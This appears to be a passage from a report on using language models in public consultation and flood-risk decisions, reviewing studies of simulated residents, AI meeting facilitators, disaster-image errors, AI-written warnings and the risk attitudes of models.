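This experiment can't establish that a skewed audience does little harm. With only ten runs for each pattern of attendance, it could easily have missed modest effects. Flattening could also explain the result, because if simulated car owners and simulated bus passengers say much the same things, it will not matter which of them attend. Cho and Wu describe AGORA as an instrument for testing how sensitive outcomes are to the process, not as a replica of real meetings, and they don't propose it as a replacement for them.

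They do, however, recommend representative simulated populations as a "conservative safeguard" when an agency can't guarantee balanced attendance. The recommendation goes beyond their evidence, because representative meetings did only slightly better than skewed ones, and the difference could be due to chance. It is also risky for the river authority, whose board might feel it had heard from the park's tenants when none had spoken.

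### The collective-risk dilemma

Agents can make decisions on people's behalf as well as give opinions. In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group must each contribute towards a shared target, and everybody may lose if the group falls short. Flood defence often works like this, and each household would prefer its neighbours to pay.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game of this kind. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose all of it with probability *p*.

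If the players split the payment equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. These amounts are equal when the risk *p* is 0.5, so the group does better on average by paying if the risk is higher and by keeping its money if the risk is lower. Each player also has a reason to pay less and hope the others make up the difference.

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. Four of them contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero, and Grok 4.20 usually contributed much more. In an earlier experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and the money protected nobody. Strong caution could explain why a model contributes at 10% risk, but not why it contributes at zero. Several models correctly identified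 the more profitable choice when asked separately but kept contributing the same amount.

Agents that cooperate with copies of themselves may fail when grouped with a different model. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target. When the researchers replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which usually paid nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

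These agents had no personas, so the experiment shows how models behave by default, not how well they imitate particular people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) gave agents personalities and had them play Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers collect points for themselves while maintaining the infrastructure that keeps them all alive. People had already played the game, so the researchers could compare the agents' results with human results.

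The agents behaved only partly like people. Agents with four cultural outlooks ranked in the same order as people with those outlooks in how often they took points at the settlement's expense. But people in all four groups spent about the same on infrastructure, whereas the agents' average spending ranged from 13 to 34 blocks of time. In games that mixed selfish and generous agents, 81% of settlements survived, far more than in recent games with people. The researchers lacked the human data to run more than two of the four proposed tests of validity, and they used a single model from 2024.

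Both studies suggest that a simulated trial would make voluntary cooperation look easier than it is. Suppose the authority offers the park a shared pump if its 60 households pledge a total of 12,000, or 200 each. Simulated tenants might well pledge 200 each and reach the target exactly. But the night worker has no savings. If she can't pay and every other household pledges 200, the total is 11,800 and the park gets no pump.

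Letting software agents make the real pledges would be worse. An agent that pays an equal share by default could commit money that a tenant needs for rent, and agents from different suppliers might not coordinate. The authority should set the target low enough that it can still be met if a few pledges are missing, and no pledge should bind tenants until they confirm it.

### Consent and mandate

Most criticism of simulated stakeholders concerns their accuracy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, trace the errors partly to the models and partly to how researchers design the simulations. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, are also concerned about justice, because models may systematically misrepresent certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge. Better models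 and designs could reduce all of these problems.

Suppose the board has a model that perfectly predicts every tenant's answer to any question about the plans, and it predicts that the tenants would accept Plan A with compensation of 1,700 a year. The tenants still have not accepted anything. They never agreed to let the model's predictions replace their own answers, and they can't object to a prediction they don't know about. A real tenant could hold out for 2,500, change her mind after talking to a neighbour or take the authority to court. Similarly, a perfect opinion poll does not elect anyone, because a mandate depends on people giving it and being able to withdraw it.

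Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also distinguish whether models *can* replace people from whether they *should*, and expect the second question to remain even if the technical faults are fixed. They cite Geddes's warning that once prediction requires few resources, "allowing individuals to retain decisional autonomy will feel increasingly costly". An authority that can simulate sixty households in a minute may well become less willing to spend two days visiting them.

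Simulating residents is defensible as long as officials use the output only to decide where to look. As defenders of simulation point out, polls don't give a mandate either, and officials guess at residents' views all the time without asking permission. Small children and future tenants can't take part at all, so simulating them might at least remind the board that they exist. These arguments don't justify minutes stating that the authority "consulted park residents" when it consulted a model. Consent also matters for the data, since a tenant who once filled in a survey about buses has not agreed to have those answers used to build a simulated version of them.

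### A rule for each use

Some uses require more of a model than others. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) distinguishes exploratory uses, such as checking the wording of a question, from standing in for a human sample and from forecasting how a population will respond to a policy. The river authority needs rules for four uses.

Officials can freely use simulated tenants to test a questionnaire. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) suggests this use because approximate answers are good enough for testing. The test might reveal that the form has no option for people who own their home but rent the land under it. Officials should then discard the simulated answers and try the form on a few real tenants.

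Teams that use simulated people to find missed concerns should treat each simulated concern as a question to ask a real person. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) provides some evidence that this helps. The researchers used simulated stakeholders to list the risks of companion chatbots, then ran workshops with 40 young chatbot users in 11 teams. Teams that started from the simulated list identified more risks than teams that started from a list by AI practitioners. The researchers present their tool as a complement to participation.

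Officials should not count how many simulated tenants raise a concern, or assume that a danger is absent because none of them mentions it. Prompts should describe a tenant's circumstances instead of their identity. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that random everyday personas usually produced a wider range of answers than demographic labels did, so "works nights and has no car" is probably a better prompt than "poor tenant".

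Estimating opinion needs a stricter rule. The authority should use a model to estimate opinion only for broad groups, and only after checking the model against questions that real residents have already answered. Wang, Shan and Ku recommend this kind of audit. The authority could hide the town's answers to five survey questions from the model, have it predict them, and publish the size of the errors beside any new estimate. It should not use simulated answers to compare the town with the park, since digital personas do poorly on rare and minority views.

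No level of accuracy would justify using a model to replace people's participation. If the park's tenants are missing from a meeting, officials should visit them, phone at a time that suits night workers, or postpone the vote. If some tenants still don't respond, the board should record in its papers how many households nobody has heard from and leave those households' views blank.

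## Using a model to run group discussion

Even if officials find an evening that suits the night worker and she comes to a meeting about the two plans, she may say nothing, because the park's owner is sitting across the table, most of the others want to talk about the wall, and nobody asks about the road. A good chair would notice this, but professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). A model facilitator is a language model that does some of the chair's work while people talk, unlike the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements between rounds of private writing.

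### What a model facilitator does

The model can keep track of who has spoken and invite quiet people in, ask for information that nobody has mentioned, restate people's positions, and raise an objection when the group agrees too quickly. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a facilitator for text chats that works like this:

1. The software checks the chat for new messages every ten seconds.
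2. If it finds one, a model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a counterargument.
3. If the highest score is above 70, a model writes that message.
4. If somebody has posted in the meantime, the software discards the message and starts again.

If the night worker had been silent for a dozen messages, the scores might be 40 for a summary, 85 for a nudge and 30 for a counterargument, so she would get a nudge.

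Automated moderation of real public discussions is older and mostly simpler. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that over 30,000 people used the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform between 2018 and 2025. People talk by video, ideally in groups of 8 to 15. The software runs a queue of speakers, limits the length of each turn and passes complaints to a human supervisor, but offers no summaries or opinions. According to *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024), a person who has not spoken for three minutes gets a private pop-up. Some pop-ups suggest the argument on the agenda that the group has discussed least. Such a suggestion could help the night worker only if the organisers had already put the road on the agenda.

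Gelauff and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Finland that compared the platform with human moderators, online and face to face. People's opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. This is reassuring about the average participant, but it doesn't show whether the same people got to speak. Online meetings also exclude some people, such as those with no quiet room at home.

### Three design choices

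An organiser has to decide who sees the model's messages. *Exploring Socially Acceptable 3D Feedback Design for Inclusive Small-Group Conversation* (2026) reviews research showing that public feedback puts more social pressure on people to change their behaviour than private feedback does, but can also embarrass them more. When Alsobay and colleagues had a model call on quiet people by name in front of the group, one participant said it had reminded them to share more, and another felt "singled out".

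Earlier work cited in *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) found private prompts more effective and better received than public ones. Córdova and colleagues tested both and found no difference in how often groups chose correctly, but people rated the public facilitator higher on seven of eight questions. Some who got private prompts disliked not knowing what the model had told the others. This is a particular concern for a public body, because a model could encourage town residents more than tenants without anyone in the room noticing. Private prompts with a complete log that the organiser can inspect seem the best compromise.

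The organiser also has to decide when the model intervenes. A fixed schedule is simple, but when Alsobay and colleagues had the model send a message every 90 seconds, some participants found the messages repetitive or felt rushed. The model's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for human facilitators.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned when to speak from 432 recorded conversations. This produced a readable list of 53 rules, such as waiting while people are exchanging messages quickly and putting one focused question to one person. In live groups of three, a model following these rules took 25% fewer turns than facilitators with instructions written by experts. Participants reported less friction (1.42 instead of 1.60 on a five-point scale) and were very slightly more comfortable speaking (4.69 instead of 4.63).

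These groups took part in a later study with different people, and every group had a facilitator, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. The share of negotiating groups that agreed on a valid split of the money also fell from 85% to 77%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't rule out that a quieter facilitator leads to fewer agreements.

Finally, the model can guide the process or give advice. Alsobay and colleagues class timekeeping, managing participation and helping the group combine its information as process, and class recommending an option as content. When a decision binds people who disagree, the organiser should limit the model to guiding the process. But a summary can also change what a group decides, as one did in an experiment with real money.

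### Praise for inclusion without more equal participation

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 at stake. In each of three rounds, people wrote down a split between three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then wrote a new split. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the real donations. The study with 204 people compared three models. The study with 675 people compared having no facilitator, a model that mainly summarised, and a model that looked for specific problems, such as agreement without reasons.

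Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely anyway. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and 196 of their written explanations mentioned inclusion. Yet the balance of participation hardly changed. The researchers measured inequality as the variance in the number of turns each group member took, which is 0 when everyone speaks equally often. The variance was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising model and 2.14 with the other model. People took slightly fewer turns when a model was present, 14 per round rather than 15.

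Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which is a little strong for their evidence. When the survey asked directly whether people had felt heard, the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one. The feeling of inclusion appeared only when people explained why they liked the facilitator. The groups were also fairly equal from the start, so there was little inequality to remove. By comparison, a group whose members took nine, five and one turns would have a variance above 10. The experiment can't show what a model would do in a meeting that a few confident people dominate, but it does show that organisers can't treat praise for a facilitator as evidence that quiet people spoke more.

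The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting model than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising model. With three charities in each round, the average share was 33%, so the larger drop was about a sixth of that. The researchers had not planned this analysis. The transcripts suggest the shift happened because the models kept restating splits that participants had proposed, which made unusual proposals seem more established.

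This could easily happen in the valley. Suppose one town resident says 5% of the budget is plenty for the park, and the model repeats the figure in three summaries. The group may start to argue about whether 5% should be 6%, although nobody has worked out what the second road costs. A model running a discussion should therefore leave proposed numbers out of its summaries until the group has discussed the reasons for them.

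### Two experiments with scattered information

The board can't use what the night worker knows about the road unless she shares it. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group gets different facts and only the combined facts reveal the best option. Groups often fail because they discuss what everyone already knows. Two experiments tested whether a model facilitator without the facts could help, and their results differed.

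| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| Decision | Which of three cities should host a sports event | Which of three candidates to hire |
| Members' own facts | All favoured the same wrong city | Each favoured a different candidate |
| Model's messages | Public, every 90 seconds and on request | Public or private, when the score passed 70 |
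| Counterarguments | No | Yes |
| Counted as correct | A majority chose the best city | All three chose the best candidate |
| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 33% |
| Correct with a model | 23% | 57% |

In the city experiment, the model got more people to contribute. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with a model, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator and 47% of those with an untrained human one. Groups with a model also mentioned about three more of the 30 facts. But their decisions were no better, and the drop from 31% to 23% in the share of groups choosing the best city could be chance. In 63% of the groups with a model, adding up the good and bad points that members had mentioned would have identified the best city, but most of these groups chose a different one.

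Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator did better because it addressed three separate problems (too much information, unequal participation and early agreement) and intervened only when needed. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in difficulty. The three members of each hiring group each leaned towards a different one of the three candidates, so one member always started out favouring the right answer, whereas nobody in the city groups did.

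A hiring group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a model as without one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading a last holdout in groups that already leaned the right way. The results for the private facilitator fit this explanation, because it improved decisions as much as the public one without significantly increasing the number of privately held facts that people shared about the best candidate. Persuading a holdout helps when the majority is right, but in the valley the holdout could be the only person who knows about the road.

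The hiring experiment also used a newer model, GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. A direct test would run both facilitators on the same task. Until then, the results suggest that an organiser should do more than ask everyone to speak. Once the night worker has mentioned the road, the facilitator should ask the group how it affects each plan.

### Dissenters with less power

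The people in these experiments were strangers with equal standing. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to that of a tenant who must speak in front of the park's owner. The researchers put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors also decided whether the junior would get a bonus, which made disagreeing seem risky for the junior.

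Each group held one discussion with a model and one without. In half the groups, the model posted its own counterarguments every eight turns. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own ideas. The seniors did not know about this channel. The researchers expected it to protect juniors better than counterarguments alone, but it made the juniors feel worse.

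| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No model | Model's counterarguments | Counterarguments and rephrased messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors with the private channel typed more text but did not send more messages, and the increase in text was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Only twelve juniors used each version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall in how safe they felt was large.

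Interviews suggest why. Seniors often disregarded the model, and one of them said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." No member loses anything when the group ignores a counterargument that the model made up, but a junior whose idea the model passed on knows that the group ignored her idea. Suppose the night worker privately tells the model that the road floods first. Several turns later, the model posts, "Should we also consider evacuation routes?", and nobody replies. She has now learned that the group doesn't care, whereas if she had said nothing, she could still have hoped that they would listen. She also can't press the point without revealing that it was hers.

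Lee and colleagues recommend requiring a response, such as a short reply from every member before a vote. They also suggest letting the sender edit the model's wording and choose when it appears, because junior members complained about the delay and the formal tone. They think rephrased messages may still be useful where people could be severely punished for disagreeing openly. A tenant who fears losing her plot may be in that position, but a private conversation with an official before the meeting is probably safer for her than a message that everyone can ignore.

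Counterarguments from the model are the better default, but they have limits. The groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, so juniors could feel better about a discussion even when the decision went against them. The model also can't raise objections that depend on facts it doesn't have. It should present its objections as questions to the group, never as the views of a simulated tenant.

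### Accepting a decision that one has lost

Whichever plan the board picks, somebody will be disappointed. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who wanted a different outcome to accept the decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing other people's experiences increases losers' consent.

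The study's 181 American participants voted on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, about half had answered a model's questions about their lives and views in a voice interview of about 45 minutes. Independently of this, about half saw a chart that arranged other participants by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Clicking on a person in the chart let them read about that person's life and hear recordings of that person talking. Everyone then saw a result that went against their own vote.

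Seeing the chart and hearing the recordings raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how people had reached it by 0.77. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and an effect of 0.7 is fairly large. The effect on willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. People did not change their views on the proposals or become more willing to talk to those who disagreed with them. The interview mainly made people feel more heard.

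The rise in trust was much smaller among people who had given an interview, about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. Tenants who have written comments and spoken at meetings would probably resemble them, but tenants could also lose their homes, whereas nobody in the experiment had to live with the result.

Trust is poor evidence that a decision was fair. The researchers staged the results and selected the people on the chart so that average support would match the outcome they had chosen, yet participants' trust still rose. The researchers did this to study how people react to losing, but an authority could use the same display to make an unfair decision more acceptable.

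In the valley, people's accounts of their experience would be better used to explain Plan B to town households. If the board chooses that plan, each of these households gives up 120 a year compared with Plan A, and many will want to know why. Recordings of tenants describing the road, made with their consent, would give them a reason. Recordings of happy town residents would not help the tenants in the same way if the board chose Plan A, because they would not keep water out of the park.

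### What the organiser should record

The organiser should record how much each group spoke. Gelauff and colleagues define speaking time as the total length of a person's turns and count the number of turns separately. Suppose ten town residents and two park tenants speak for a total of 48 minutes at a meeting, and the tenants speak for 4 of those minutes. The tenants make up 17% of the participants but have 8% of the speaking time, about half of what they would have if everyone spoke equally. The organiser should also report the model's share. In the charity study that compared models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 82% of the words in its groups.

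To find out whether nudges help, the software can skip some at random, as the Stanford platform does with about 15% of them. The organiser can then compare how often people speak up when a nudge is sent and when it is skipped, though this takes many meetings.

Speaking time doesn't show whether anybody listened, so the organiser should also track what happens to particular facts. Before the meeting, officials can ask each group privately which facts the discussion must not miss, such as a flooded road. Afterwards, someone who did not run the meeting can check whether anybody mentioned each fact, whether anyone responded, and whether it appears in the reasons for the group's recommendation. They can also ask members what they would have recommended if the fact were false. If members would have recommended the same plan for the same reasons, the fact did not affect the decision, even if it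 appears in the minutes.

Finally, the organiser should ask people privately whether they felt safe to object, and report the answers by group, since an average would hide two unhappy tenants among ten contented town residents. The authority should combine the answers from several meetings before publishing them, so that the park's owner can't identify the tenants. The form should also ask whether there was anything people wanted to say but didn't. If the night worker writes that the road floods first, an official can phone her before the board votes.

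## Checking a model's advice on who should bear risk

A week before the vote, suppose an official gives a language model the comments, the summary, the flood map and the records of past floods, and asks what the authority should do. The model replies:

"The park has suffered little damage in past floods. The authority should protect the areas with the highest expected losses. It should put off the second road until there is better evidence. Town households should come first because there are more of them."

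Each sentence can be wrong in a different way:

- The facts. The park may have suffered a great deal of damage that the records leave out.
- The target. "Expected losses" means money here, but the board also set a limit on each resident's chance of death.
- The attitude to risk. Putting off the road sounds careful, but the tenants go on living with one exit that floods.
- The priority among people. The model counts households, although the board chose equity weights.

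Officials can check the facts in a model's advice against the evidence, and its target and priority against the standard the board recorded. The attitude to risk is harder to see because it often appears only as a recommendation to wait.

### Damage that the picture does not show

Some models accept images as well as text, so emergency services could use them to search satellite pictures for wrecked buildings. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, tested 27 of these models on 240 pairs of pictures from 43 disasters. Each pair showed an area before the disaster, with every building intact, and afterwards, with damage. The researchers always asked whether the picture showed damaged buildings, and changed only the sentence before the question, which named a place but never mentioned a disaster. Some of the names were controls, places without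 a well-known disaster.

| Place named in the request | Damage reported in intact scenes | Damage reported in damaged scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place in the picture | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A control place | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Telling models the true place made them report more damage whether or not there was any, so it didn't help them tell wrecked streets from intact ones. Adding the date of the disaster raised the false alarm rate to 21.6%. When given a place and date, models reported damage in 9% of answers about a plain grey rectangle.

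The false alarms mainly involved famous disaster sites. The increase was 29 percentage points for southwestern Haiti, which had an earthquake in 2021, and 26 for the port of Beirut, where an explosion killed many people in 2020. In models whose internal numbers are public, the increase was more closely related to how much the model had learned about a disaster from text than to the death toll. When these models did not recognise a recent disaster, naming its place and date did not raise false alarms.

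Leaving out the place name does not solve the problem, because a model can guess the location from the picture. Chen and colleagues also showed models pictures of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries. When the public models mistakenly placed a picture from a country without recent armed conflict in a country with one, they reported damage in 19% of answers, compared with 7% otherwise. Their most common wrong guess was Ukraine.

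The opposite error, missing real damage, is more likely for a mobile-home park that no newspaper has written about. When the request gave a control name, models missed the damage in 45.5% of damaged scenes, compared with 31.5% when it named no place. The researchers put these names on pictures of other places, so this is indirect evidence about obscure towns. Still, it suggests that a model could overlook real damage in the valley just because little has happened there before.

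These errors also changed decisions. In a simulated emergency, models could send one rescue team to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster's name and the damaged site had the control name than when the names were swapped. No human analyst checked the decisions, although one normally would in a real emergency.

Buying a larger model or better pictures may not reduce the effect of naming a place and date. In three families of models, the effect grew with model size, and it tripled when models were shown the "before" and "after" pictures together. Telling models to rely only on what the picture showed cut the effect from 14.5 to 3.3 points, but also cut detection of real damage by 21.3 points.

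The most useful remedy for an authority is probably to ask the model about each picture with and without the place name, and have a person review every picture where the answers differ. When Chen and colleagues withheld such answers, 16.5% of cases were left without one, so a person would have to review about one picture in six. Someone should also check a sample of the other pictures, since a model can guess the location even without the name, and its two answers may then match.

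### Warnings that a model writes or translates

False facts are most dangerous in a warning, because people have little time to check it. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias, a meteorologist in Alabama found that a county emergency manager had published a chatbot's inaccurate graphic of where high winds might strike. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts think many already do. The tools are attractive because emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out things the public needs to know, but when staff use them despite a ban, nobody checks what they publish.

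A model without current data can do harm by wrongly implying that conditions are calm. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed 69 cases with real American weather alerts through an assistant built on Claude. When the assistant could not see the alerts, it implied that conditions were calm in 26 cases (38%). Telling it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts did not help. It then implied calm in 31 cases, though chance could explain the difference. When it could see the alerts, it implied calm in none.

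Supplying the alerts created a different problem under neutral instructions, because the assistant then raised some alarm in 87.5% of the 32 cases with no alert. It raised none in those cases under the developers' full instructions. One person labelled all the answers in the alert cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, an authority has to test the assistant on days without alerts as well as days with them. It also needs people to read the answers, because an automatic search for telltale phrases missed 53 of the 57 false reassurances.

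People may well trust such messages. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin ran emergency advertisements on Facebook, some made by people and some by AI. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025), viewers often found the AI advertisements more credible. The AI advertisements also caused more concern, while the human ones made people feel safer. That concern might lead people to prepare, though clicks and comments can't show whether anybody did. Credibility is useful when a warning is right, but it would have made the Alabama graphic more harmful.

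People who need information in another language often get either a model's translation or none at all. Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* that 26 million people in the United States have limited English, yet agencies send over 80% of wildfire emergency messages only in English. At the US National Weather Service, an AI system cut the time needed to translate a hurricane product into Spanish from an hour to under ten minutes, although the service paused its translations in April 2025.

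AI translations of emergency advice can still mislead people about what to do. Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, had ChatGPT translate Australian earthquake instructions and tested how native speakers understood them. The English text told people not to use a doorway unless it was strong and close by. Only 44% of Spanish speakers and 66% of Chinese speakers understood that this was about sheltering under a door frame, and some Spanish speakers thought it told them not to open a door. The researchers chose the passages that looked worst, so the full translations were better than these figures suggest, and the model came from 2024. The translations improved considerably when ChatGPT was asked to list the features of good warnings in each language and then revise its work, but the researchers still want a person to check the result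 and take responsibility for it.

A translation service can also fail speakers of languages it claims to support. An American emergency centre introduced a service that translates text messages to 911 and advertised it for 55 languages. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, visited the centre with an Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker, and both had trouble using the service. It handled formal Arabic, which people rarely use in texts, and it handled Nepali only in its traditional script, while most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. Staff had received no data on the service's accuracy, no human translator checked its output, and senders were not told that a machine was translating their messages.

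Floods come without much notice, but the river authority can prepare most of a warning's wording years before. It could write "Leave now. The only road out of the park floods before the homes do", have it translated, and ask two tenants who speak each language what they would do on reading it. On the night of a flood, officials would only need to fill in the time and the shelter's address.

### Predicting the wrong thing

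Even with accurate facts, a model may answer a different question from the one that matters. Suppose the fire service pumped water out of the park in eight of the last ten floods, and damage in those floods averaged 500 per home. In the other two it averaged 6,000. The average in the records is:

(8 × 500 + 2 × 6,000) / 10 = 1,600

If losses on the town's riverside streets, where nobody pumps, average 2,000 per home, a model working from the records will rank the park as safer. It might then recommend moving the pumps to the town. The park's losses would then rise towards 6,000 per home, because the pumps had kept its recorded losses low.

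Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency, meaning that past decisions affected the outcomes in the data. Let *Y* be the recorded damage, *X* the known features of a home, and *T* equal 1 if the fire service pumped and 0 if it didn't. Let *Y*(0) be the damage that would occur without pumping, and E the average. The authority needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the average damage without pumping for homes with those features, but a model that uses all the records estimates E[*Y* | *X*]. One remedy is to use only the floods without pumping:

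E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This is correct only if the floods with and without pumping were otherwise alike, after allowing for *X*. If the fire service stayed away twice because those floods were mild, even 6,000 is too low for a severe one. Two floods are also very little evidence, so officials should ask the engineers for an estimate instead of relying on the formula.

Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk in child welfare, healthcare and job training. In each setting, the right thing to predict was what would happen without help. The figures are the share of programs that used a suitable method.

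| Models and request | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Newer, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older, setting described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer, setting described | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Describing the setting meant explaining in plain language how the help affects outcomes and when officials would use the predictions. This was enough for the newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so an official who knows about the pumps can prevent most of these mistakes with a sentence or two. This doesn't work if the official doesn't know about the pumps, because the model can't infer them from a table that omits them.

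Without guidance, the newer models often described the problem but didn't fix it. This happened in 57% of the child-welfare responses, and in most of those the text included a warning that the program did not predict what the risk would be without help. An official who ran the program without reading the explanation would miss the warning. The researchers used another model to score the programs and checked a sample themselves, and their scores closely matched the model's.

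A model can also predict something convenient to measure instead of what people care about. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs in order to estimate their needs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. In the valley, repair bills would similarly understate some residents' needs. Destroying a mobile home worth 30,000 costs less than flooding the ground floor of a large house, but the mobile home's tenant loses everything. An official can catch this by asking the model to state in one sentence what it predicted, for whom, and under which decision, then comparing the answer with the board's record.

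### A cautious model

Two advisers can agree on the facts and the target but disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. Economists measure this attitude with small gambles. In one, a person has $10 and may bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the amount bet. Each dollar bet gains $0.155 on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67). Someone who cared only about the average would bet all $10, while someone who dislikes risk would bet less.

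Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave this and four other tests to 50 models. Some models always bet everything, while others bet little or nothing. Each model behaved consistently across the tests. The researchers then trained five models further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2% to 8%, so a model that used to bet $6.00 would bet between $5.52 and $5.88.

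That is a small change, but more training of this kind can have a much larger effect. In an earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), a small model trained in all three values described itself as risk-averse 98% of the time. Telling it to seek risk did not fully reverse this. The models in these experiments are now old, and developers have changed their methods, so the figures may not hold for current models. The finding still explains how an authority could get more cautious advice after a supplier's update even if nobody chose more caution.

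A single score for caution would be misleading. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues gave 12 models a psychology questionnaire that asks people how likely they are to do 50 risky things. GPT-4o mini scored 78 out of 100 for recreational risks, such as dangerous sports, but 32 for health and safety risks. Models can't do these things, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would advise a flood board. But the results suggest that officials should test a model on flood decisions rather than rely on a general rating.

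### Why caution is not neutral

Whom a model protects or burdens by advising "not yet" depends on the proposal. If it advises against the second road because the evidence is incomplete, the tenants remain in danger and the town saves money. If it advises against a high wall that would push water into the park, the tenants are safer but the town remains more exposed to flooding.

The same is true of warnings. Suppose leaving for a night costs a tenant 150 in lost wages and a room, and being at home when the water comes costs 15,000 in belongings that she could otherwise have saved. If *p* is the chance of a flood, leaving is cheaper on average when:

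p × 15,000 > 150, or p > 0.01

The night worker should leave if the chance of flooding is above 1%, even before counting the danger to her life. To avoid needless alarm, a model might warn her only when the chance reaches 50%. It would issue few false alarms and look reliable, because nobody counts the nights when tenants were in danger and received no message. But warning too readily also does harm, because after nine false alarms she will have lost 1,350 and may ignore the tenth warning.

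The attempts to stop models from inventing damage had this problem too. A rule against reporting damage on weak evidence spares an intact town an unnecessary search, but it may delay the rescue of people under a collapsed building elsewhere. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how many places of each kind there are and how bad each mistake is, which the false-alarm rate alone can't show.

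Officials shouldn't assume that a cautious model favours doing nothing. In the game that Huynh and colleagues ran, most models kept paying for protection even when there was no risk. Officials can check what a model favours by asking the same question in reverse. They could ask in one conversation whether to add the second road to the plan, and in another whether to remove it. If the answer is no both times, the model favours whatever is already in the plan. With fifty such proposals, officials could count how often this happens and see who would have benefited from the protection that was left out.

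The board can then replace "be careful" with a numerical rule, such as "advise people to leave when the chance of flooding is above 1%". Since instructions may not fully override a model's tendencies, officials should check that the model follows the rule at 0.5%, 2% and 10%, and again after every update.

### Who Gets the Kidney?

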